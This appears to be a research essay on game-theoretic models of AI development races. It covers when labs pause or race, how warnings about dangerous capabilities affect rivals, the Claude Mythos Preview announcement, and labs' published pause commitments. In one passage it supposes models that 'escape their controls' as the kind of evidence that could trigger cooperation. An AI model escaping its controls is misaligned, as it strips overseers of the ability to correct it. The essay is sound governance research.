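In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the 2026 draft of the paper on the suicide region, Tan still finds that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy. But a disaster also hits both firms equally in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the shared catastrophe can't fully explain why the two models' results differ.

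The models reach opposite results because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, if the follower holds back, the leader deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster, so waiting doesn't reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the leader holds back, the frontier stops moving away from safety at least until the rival catches up, and the rival may then hold back too.

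Tan's other main assumption, that the winner takes everything, isn't enough to produce his result. Suppose second place in the two-lab example is worth 0 instead of 10, and the risks are 50 and 95 percent. If a catastrophe is no worse than losing, a lab facing a racer should race, because racing is worth 2.5 and pausing is worth 0. But if a catastrophe is worse than losing by just 6, racing is worth −3.2 and pausing is worth −3, so, as before, the extra danger from joining outweighs the prize.

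Tan argues that models in which danger leads to restraint describe the situation before a race begins, when players can still choose whether to cooperate, whereas his model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. This seems right about the last stage of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and has no time to notice a pause and respond. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop and restart at any point in the race, and pacing can still be an equilibrium. Tan's result therefore depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless, which can be false even when a race is well under way.

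### The RAND model

Both results appear in the model by Abraham and colleagues at the policy institute RAND. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If one country keeps to the baseline pace while the other accelerates, the slower one has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If at least one country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With illustrative values of A = 100, B = 10 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 90 = 27. If c is below 27, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is above 27, neither benefits from accelerating first, so both keeping to the baseline is an equilibrium.

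Both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium, however large c is. Once its rival has accelerated, a country incurs c whatever it does, and it gains 27 by accelerating whether c is 40 or 1,000. This is the same cancellation as Tan's, but it applies only when the rival is already racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries brought more danger than one. With these numbers, if the second country's acceleration raised c by more than 27, following a rival into the race would leave that country worse off.

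They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 5 in each such round. If the countries fix their pace at the start, restraint is stable only when c is above 72, because the extra earnings add up. If each can instead respond to another's acceleration by accelerating permanently, which ends the extra earnings, c only has to be above about 7. This threat works only if the countries can detect each other's acceleration, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

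The countries in that model are equals, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead of the other and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find the three outcomes already described (both race, both pause, or either one depending on trust), plus a fourth they call "subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower also races while the leader waits, but the follower adds no danger until it passes the leader. If trailing labs are dangerous even while behind, a leader's restraint is worth less.

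### Experiments with known and unknown danger points

Fudenberg and Koh's firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this knowledge matters a lot. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment in which 500 students in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. The chips represented cuts in emissions, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than were needed to avoid the danger point, every member lost €15.

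Some groups knew that the danger point was exactly 150 chips, so each player had to buy all ten cheap chips and, on average, five expensive ones. Other groups knew only that it lay within a range, with every value equally likely. Players first made non-binding pledges and then chose how much to contribute.

| Danger point | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
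|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 treatment still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the 100–200 treatment, only one group reduced its risk at all, by seven percent. The difference between the top two rows and the other three is highly significant (p < 0.01), but the difference between the 150 and 145–155 treatments is not significant (p = 0.23).

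Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that players' behavior would change when the range was 15.8 chips wide. An expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after its own €0.05 return. If the danger point is between 145 and 155, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the player who buys it. If the danger point is between 140 and 160, the chip reduces the chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75. As in the two-lab example, a player's incentive for restraint depends on how much that restraint lowers the danger to that player.

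In their earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew where the danger point was. For AI, this suggests that evidence of where the danger begins (for example, that models above a certain level escape their controls) would encourage cooperation more than evidence that a catastrophe would be worse than expected.

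But detection usually comes in the middle of a race, when the players may already be used to not cooperating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of the danger point, players lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups began knowing only that the danger point was between $0 and $240. In round six, they unexpectedly learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

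The narrower warning increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, while the wider one did not. Warnings can therefore help even when they come late, but perhaps only if they are much more precise than most evidence about AI is likely to be.

None of these players could win a prize by getting ahead of the others, so the experiments probably understate how hard it is for labs to cooperate. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han did include a prize. In the simplified evolutionary model that accompanies it, always choosing Unsafe does best when the private risk is low, and playing safe depending on what the rival does works best when the risk is high. The high-risk case is similar to the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint is stable only if each side expects the other to keep to it.

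### A danger in one lab's system

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all firms face the same hazard, as do all countries in Abraham and colleagues' model, so evidence about the danger applies to everyone. But a real detection concerns one particular system, and other labs' systems may not share its cause.

Suppose Lab A finds that its system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while Lab B's still has a 10 percent chance. If both race, the combined risk is 55 percent.

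| Expected payoff (Lab A, Lab B) | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 50, 50 | 9, 81 |
| Lab A races | 45, 5 | 22.5, 22.5 |

Lab B does better by racing no matter what Lab A does. Lab A would pause if Lab B did, but it expects Lab B to race, so it races too, with a system it thinks has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If Lab B's system had the same risk, a joint pause would be an equilibrium.

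Lab A drops out only if it estimates its own risk at above 80 percent, or above 27 percent if each lab would lose a further 100 in a catastrophe. Lab B then races alone, and the discovery has given it no reason to slow down.

This kind of flaw may also be easier to fix. If Lab A repairs its system and the risks return to 10 and 20 percent, both labs are back in the original prisoner's dilemma, and the discovery has only delayed the race.

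Rival labs' models are more likely to have a dangerous capability in common than a dangerous behavior, because the labs are trying to build models that can do the same things. Dangerous behavior may come from one lab's mistake or from methods all the labs use, and the lab that finds it may not know which for some time.

### The same evidence, read differently

Even when a danger is shared, labs may disagree about how large it is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it, which they list as a limitation of their model. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state's choice depends on how bad it believes a catastrophe would be.

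Suppose Lab A reads a test as showing risks of 50 and 70 percent, while Lab B thinks the test was flawed and still believes the risks are 10 and 20 percent. Lab B will race. Lab A would have kept to a joint pause, but with Lab B racing, it gets 15 by racing and 5 by pausing, so it races too.

Both labs may race even if they agree about the danger. If both accept the higher figures, but each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other has dismissed them, each puts the chance of its rival pausing at no more than 60 percent. That is below the two thirds each needs to pause itself, so both race. This can happen even if neither doubts that the other is sincere about what it found. Only at risks like 50 and 95 percent would a lab that accepts the evidence pause regardless of what its rival believes, and the rival could still carry on.

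Opinions about the risk are likely to differ widely. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, so about half or more put the chance lower. In the two-lab example with independent risks, and a catastrophe no worse than losing, the labs pause together only if each puts its own added risk at 44 percent or more. If each lab would lose 310 in a catastrophe, 10 percent is enough, which is close to where the researchers' estimates divide.

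The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on competing. If they meant it, they would learn little from another warning that AI is dangerous. To choose restraint, they would need evidence that their own company's racing adds to the danger, or a reason to expect their rivals to stop.

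## What rivals learn from a lab's warning

When a lab's own tests reveal a danger, its rivals usually learn of it only if the lab tells them. A warning gives them a reason to be cautious, but it may also give them a reason to hurry, since a lab that has found a dangerous capability may be further ahead than they thought. They may also not believe the warning, since the lab that issues it benefits if they slow down.

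### Why a truthful warning can speed up a rival

In Ding's model, a lab can issue a warning only if it has evidence others can verify, so disbelief is not a factor. Lab A has just evaluated its system and knows whether it found a dangerous capability, whether its research has reached an advanced stage, and how much work a report would take, including checking the evidence and removing details useful to attackers.

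Lab B sees only whether Lab A issues a warning. Lab B then either keeps to its planned schedule or accelerates, for instance by bringing forward a training run. The warning doesn't include Lab A's progress, so Lab B has to infer it. Meanwhile, defenders use the warning to reduce the danger, for example by patching vulnerable software.

The model's main quantities, with illustrative values, are:

- q = 0.6 is the chance that a lab is advanced, given that it has found a danger.
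- u = 0.4 is how likely Lab B must think it is that Lab A is advanced before accelerating pays, once the danger is confirmed.
- K_H = 4 is what an advanced lab loses if its rival accelerates, and K_L = 2 is what a less advanced lab loses. An advanced lab loses more because it has a lead to protect.
- C = 10 is the highest possible cost of reporting. A lab's actual cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10.
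- b is what a lab gains by reporting, before costs. It includes the lab's own protection from an accident and any subsidy or good publicity.

The value of u depends on what Lab B stands to gain and lose. Suppose that catching up is worth 10 to Lab B if Lab A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Accelerating reduces Lab B's payoff by 2, plus another 2 for accident risk if the danger is real, so u is 4/10. Suppose also that one evaluation in five finds a danger, and that only 10 percent of labs that find none are advanced. Before any news, Lab B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Lab A is advanced, and it would need that chance to be 24 percent to accelerate. Confirming the danger raises this threshold to u, or 40 percent. But if every lab reported every danger it found, a report would also raise Lab B's estimate of the chance that Lab A is advanced to 60 percent, and Lab B would accelerate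 despite fully believing the warning.

A warning can lead Lab B to accelerate only if q is greater than u. Otherwise, the danger outweighs the news of progress.

Labs don't report every danger, because they anticipate how a rival will react. A lab warns only if its reporting cost is below b, its gain from warning, minus its expected loss from the rival's reaction. When b is 2.8 and Lab B never accelerates, 28 percent of labs of each type warn. Lab B then believes there is a 60 percent chance that a lab that warns is advanced, so it would do better to accelerate. But if Lab B always accelerated, an advanced lab would never warn, since it would lose 4 to gain 2.8. Every warning would then come from a lab with no lead worth chasing, so accelerating would be pointless.

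In the only equilibrium with warnings, Lab B accelerates after half of them. An advanced lab then warns if its cost is below 2.8 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.8, and 8 percent of advanced labs have a cost that low. A less advanced lab warns if its cost is below 1.8, and 18 percent do. Given how many labs of each type find dangers, 40 percent of warnings come from advanced labs. This share equals u, so Lab B is indifferent between accelerating and not.

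In general, Lab B accelerates with probability b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

With these numbers b† is 5.6.

Suppose a subsidy for reporting raises b to 4.2. If Lab B still accelerated after only half of warnings, the share of advanced labs that warn would rise from 8 to 22 percent, and the share of other labs that warn from 18 to 32 percent. Lab B's belief that a warning came from an advanced lab would then rise from 40 to 51 percent, so it would accelerate more often. That would discourage advanced labs from warning, until the belief fell back to 40 percent.

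| | b = 2.8 | b = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn after finding a danger | 8% | 12% |
| Other labs that warn after finding a danger | 18% | 27% |
| Lab B's belief that the sender is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings after which Lab B accelerates | 50% | 75% |
| Dangerous findings that lead to acceleration | 6% | 13.5% |

The subsidy increases warnings by half but more than doubles accelerations. An official who judged the subsidy by the published warnings would see more of them, all true and from the same mix of labs, and would miss the faster race. The belief stays at exactly 40 percent only because Lab B has a single, known cost of accelerating. If rivals' costs vary, the belief rises a little with the subsidy, but warnings and accelerations both still rise.

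If b is no more than K_L, the model has a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because Lab B would take any warning as proof that the sender is advanced. Ding considers this equilibrium less plausible, since less advanced labs have the most to gain by breaking the silence. The model also assumes that Lab B can still catch up. If Lab A's lead were insurmountable, learning of it would discourage Lab B from accelerating.

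### Do such warnings still reduce the risk?

Ding shows that if a lab's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, warnings lower the overall accident risk even though they prompt rivals to accelerate. Reporting burdens the lab and the rival's acceleration harms it, so it wouldn't warn if it expected the acceleration to add more danger than the defenders removed.

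In Ding's illustration, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and the rival's acceleration raises it by 4. If Lab A would lose 50 in an accident and gets nothing else from reporting, b is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5. Lab B then accelerates after 27 percent of warnings, so each warning lowers the risk by 1.9 points on average.

A subsidy weakens this guarantee. At b = 2.8, each warning lowers the risk by only 1 point. At 4.2, warnings don't change the risk, and above that they raise it. A small subsidy can still be worthwhile because it leads to more warnings, and with these numbers the best subsidy is 0.6. Publicity has the same effect as a subsidy, so a lab that warns partly to impress customers may be adding to the danger even if everything it reports is true.

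A confidential channel may do more good than a subsidy. Suppose Lab A can report to defenders without Lab B finding out, but this reaches fewer defenders and lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3. At b = 2.8, a confidential report is worth 2.3 to Lab A, 0.5 less than a public one. If Lab B's reaction to public warnings lowered their value to advanced labs by more than 0.5 on average, advanced labs would all report confidentially, and Lab B would have no reason to chase the other labs that still warned in public. Lab B therefore accelerates after only 12.5 percent of public warnings, down from 50 percent.

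The share of advanced labs that report rises from 8 to 23 percent, with about half of those labs reporting confidentially. The share of other labs that report rises from 18 to 25.5 percent, and the total reduction in accident risk is almost five times as large. These gains depend on the confidential channel not leaking. If the law instead required labs to publish every finding, the rival would be 60 percent sure that each lab publishing one was advanced, and would accelerate every time.

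### When rivals suspect exaggeration

In practice, evidence of danger is often harder to verify than Ding assumes. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore considers rivals who suspect that a warning exaggerates the risk. In the model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

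The paper finds that labs can get stuck with risk thresholds that are too high, because each fears losing its place in the race if it acts. Even a compelling warning then fails to make them act together. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of a system to stay in its old state once conditions have changed.

Similarly, in the two-lab example, pausing together and racing together are both equilibria if a catastrophe is no worse than losing and a warning shows that each racing lab adds a 60 percent risk. The labs would therefore continue whichever they were both already doing.

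The other finding is that a lab can undermine trust by disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a lab runs five independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. Even if its system is harmless, the chance of at least one alarm is 41 percent. A rival that sees only the alarming result can't know how many reassuring ones the lab left out. If it expects labs to leave out reassuring results, it will also discount warnings from a lab that left out nothing.

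According to the paper, rivals are most likely to believe a warning when they are close to verifying the evidence themselves. But a rival that can nearly reproduce a dangerous capability has nearly built the dangerous system, so the labs most likely to believe the warning have the least time to act on it. If the warning is about a model's dangerous conduct, even an equally advanced rival might need access to that model to check the claim. An independent evaluator could help in both cases, if rivals trust it.

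### Knowing who is ahead

Rivals with enough capability to verify a danger that another lab reports are also close enough to that lab to compete hard with it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that it can be dangerous for such rivals to know how their progress compares.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. The other teams get 1 − e if the winner succeeds, where e is their "enmity". At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team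 as a disaster.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. A leader that is 1 ahead can choose complete safety and still win, because the runner-up couldn't catch up even by taking no precautions.

For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

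| μ and e | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A low μ means that cutting safety matters more for winning than capability does, so the risk is higher. Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but labs know something about their own capabilities, so comparing the last two columns is more relevant. Openness raises the risk in the first two rows of that comparison and lowers it in the third, where enmity and μ are both low.

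Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race in which luck also affects who wins. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when even a small lead makes victory very likely. Two rivals compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and this usually outweighs the extra danger when they learn that they are close.

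This also fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that secrecy makes restraint harder, because the firms in their model can respond to what they see. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, so they learn only how hard they have to compete. A warning that reveals a narrow lead is therefore most dangerous when the labs cannot respond to each other's restraint.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

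Anthropic publicly warned about its own model on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company didn't plan to release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

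Anthropic described three vulnerabilities that maintainers had already fixed, including one that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed ones, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that others can later use to check that the document hasn't changed. This keeps the details from attackers, but outsiders must wait to judge the findings.

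Anthropic included benchmark results in its announcement and said the model had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks, so rivals didn't have to infer its progress the way Lab B does in Ding's model. One of the partners was Google, which develops competing models. Anthropic also called the new capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead in AI technology", so its warning included an argument for racing against other countries.

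Some people doubted how exceptional Mythos Preview was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview that Ding cites. Researchers at the security firm Aisle found that widely available models could already find some of the same vulnerabilities, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two days after the announcement. If public models can find such flaws, Mythos Preview looks less exceptional, but the danger is more widespread.

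An independent evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute supported much of the warning. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the model to be "a step up" from earlier ones, in a field where models were already improving rapidly. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that OpenAI was delaying its next model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests.

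The warning could still be true even if Altman was right about the marketing. But Ding's model counts publicity as an outside reward, so if Anthropic expected the announcement to win it customers, its decision to publish doesn't show that it expected the warning to lower the overall risk. The usage credits were a real cost, though free credits can also win customers.

OpenAI also responded with products, or at least released some soon afterwards:

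- In February, before the warning, it had started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security workers models with fewer restrictions.
- By 9 April, it was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners.
- On 14 April, it expanded the programme to thousands of people and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests.
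- In late April, it released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse.
- On 7 May, it gave vetted defenders a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI presented itself as an alternative to Anthropic's restricted release. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

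GPT-5.5 was almost as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. In the AI Security Institute's tests, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). No model before these two had completed it. The Decoder reported that the difference between the two models on a separate set of hacking tasks was within the margin of error. Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent on those tasks, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4 percent.

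The timing of these events doesn't establish that Anthropic's warning led OpenAI to accelerate. OpenAI's access programme was already two months old when Anthropic issued the warning, and OpenAI had probably begun work earlier on the product it was finalising two days afterwards. GPT-5.5 came out just over two weeks after the warning, almost certainly too soon for OpenAI to have started training it in response. OpenAI could have brought the release forward, but Ding notes that public records can't show whether it did. They also can't separate what OpenAI might have inferred from the warning from what it could read in the benchmarks.

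Some of these products wouldn't count as acceleration in Ding's model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the Cyber version wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive. Giving defenders wider access is different from bringing forward a training run. An outsider would need OpenAI's training and release plans from before 7 April to find out whether it brought one forward.

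There is better evidence that OpenAI responds to news of progress in general. Ding cites OpenAI's own account that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours contained no warning of danger, so they gave OpenAI only a reason to hurry.

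## What one lab's pause achieves

A lab that finds a danger in its own system can stop working on that system, whether or not it warns anyone else. The leading labs have published policies on when they would stop and what they would do if their rivals carried on.

### What the labs have promised

Three of these policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). Each company wrote its own policy and can change it.

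| | What triggers a stop | Who decides | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No promise to stop |
| OpenAI | A model with "Critical" capability, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's |
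| Google DeepMind | A model at a "critical capability level", which stays unreleased until the company accepts the case that it is safe | Internal governance bodies | Google DeepMind may not adopt some measures unless others do |

OpenAI's wording is the most direct. The company tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In hacking, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it controls how long the halt lasts.

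In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing only the internal activities that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

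OpenAI's clause about rivals applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system (High is the level below Critical) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, says so publicly, and remains more protective than the rival. Two labs that both followed this clause couldn't push each other's safeguards lower, because each would have to remain more protective than the other, but one careless lab could still lower the standard for everyone else.

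Google DeepMind reasons that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them, so whether it adopts them may depend on what other developers do.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

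Anthropic withdrew the promise six weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, citing a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers, and that if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The lab that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hadn't yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

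Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to models it calls "highly capable", which roughly means that the models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
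- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that most worries people who expect a race to resume after a warning. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it chooses.

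GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, points out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard, though GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy a massive change and argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional.

A conditional promise isn't necessarily weaker than an unconditional one, though. If a lab will hold back regardless, a rival gains nothing by reciprocating, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain restraint by making their own depend on the other's. Anthropic's promise is weak because of the evidence it requires. Doubt about a single competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment, and the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

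The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse. If its reason for going ahead rests largely on the risks other developers already pose, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### How long a lead lasts

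Anthropic's first commitment amounts to a promise to use its lead time for safety. If rivals keep their pace, a lab that pauses stays ahead only if the pause is shorter than its lead. With a three-month lead, for example, a two-month pause leaves the lab one month ahead, while a five-month pause leaves it two months behind.

The lead between the top American labs may be only weeks. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking and came out just over two weeks after Anthropic's warning. This comparison is a rough guide at best, because it covers one skill and announcement dates don't show how long each lab had been using its model internally. The gap with China seems longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. On these figures, an American lab that paused for three months would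 probably stay ahead of its Chinese competitors but fall behind another American lab.

Losing first place may matter less than it sounds. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. For a lab with two rivals who are level with each other, this gives:

| Lead before | Pause | Lead after | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | Falls from 55% to 44% |
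| 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | Falls from 37% to 35% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 4 months behind | Falls from 37% to 27% |

The lab loses 10 or 11 percentage points from the six-month pause whether or not its rivals overtake it, because arriving first helps in this market but doesn't decide who wins. In a winner-takes-all race, the lab would lose almost nothing from a pause unless its rivals caught up, in which case it would lose nearly everything.

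Subtracting the length of a pause from a lab's lead can also overstate how much of the lead is lost. Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months even if it stops capability research, so the lab resumes with more than it had. By the model's formulas, a six-month stop delays the finish by only about 2.4 months if it begins at the start of the 18-month critical period, and by 5.2 months if it begins in month 15. The assumption depends on investors continuing to pay for chips that the lab isn't using for capability research.

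### What Gan's model says about acting alone

The critical period in Gan's model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Danger rises with capability, while safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces the danger at every later level of capability.

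| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the common rule also made every lab spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent, compared with 53.6 percent if the labs spent the same share on safety but were still racing.

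The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because the inputs are scenario assumptions rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates are lower still, at 5 to 10 percent.

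When only one lab holds back, most of the benefit disappears:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if it acts alone | Catastrophe if all labs do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, a lab acting alone achieves 27 percent of what a common rule would. Most of this comes directly from the lab's own pause. Each lab accounts for a third of the danger, so if one nearly stops and the others don't react, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 61 percent. The rivals' partial slowdown lowers it further, to 57 percent.

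Eighteen percentage points is still a large reduction for one company to make, but that figure depends on the assumption that each lab adds its own share of danger. If the danger is the same whether or not this lab takes part, as the argument for racing assumes, pausing alone would not reduce it.

In the model, a lab also wouldn't pause voluntarily. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period and gets 1.39 at full speed. Labs under a common rule would accept another month of delay if it lowered this total by 0.0025. A racing lab would need a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, almost entirely because the delay would lower its odds of winning. A voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold for the same reason.

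Gan finds that one other arrangement, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, would slow labs as much as a common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

### What a short stop achieves

The restraint in those tables lasts for the whole period, whereas a pause after an alarm might last two weeks. In Gan's calibration, a month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 units of knowledge, and each unit divides the remaining danger by about 2.7. If every lab paused for two weeks, the remaining danger would therefore fall by about 4 percent. A six-month pause would cut it by about 40 percent.

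That doesn't count the danger from the labs' existing models, which remain in use during the pause. This danger adds little near the start of the period. The table below includes it and follows Gan in assuming that computing power doesn't grow during the pause. The last column assumes that the two rivals carry on exactly as before.

| Length of stop, at the start | Catastrophe if all three labs stop | Catastrophe if one lab stops |
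|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Half a month | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| 6 months | 57% | 70% |
| 12 months | 40% | 67% |

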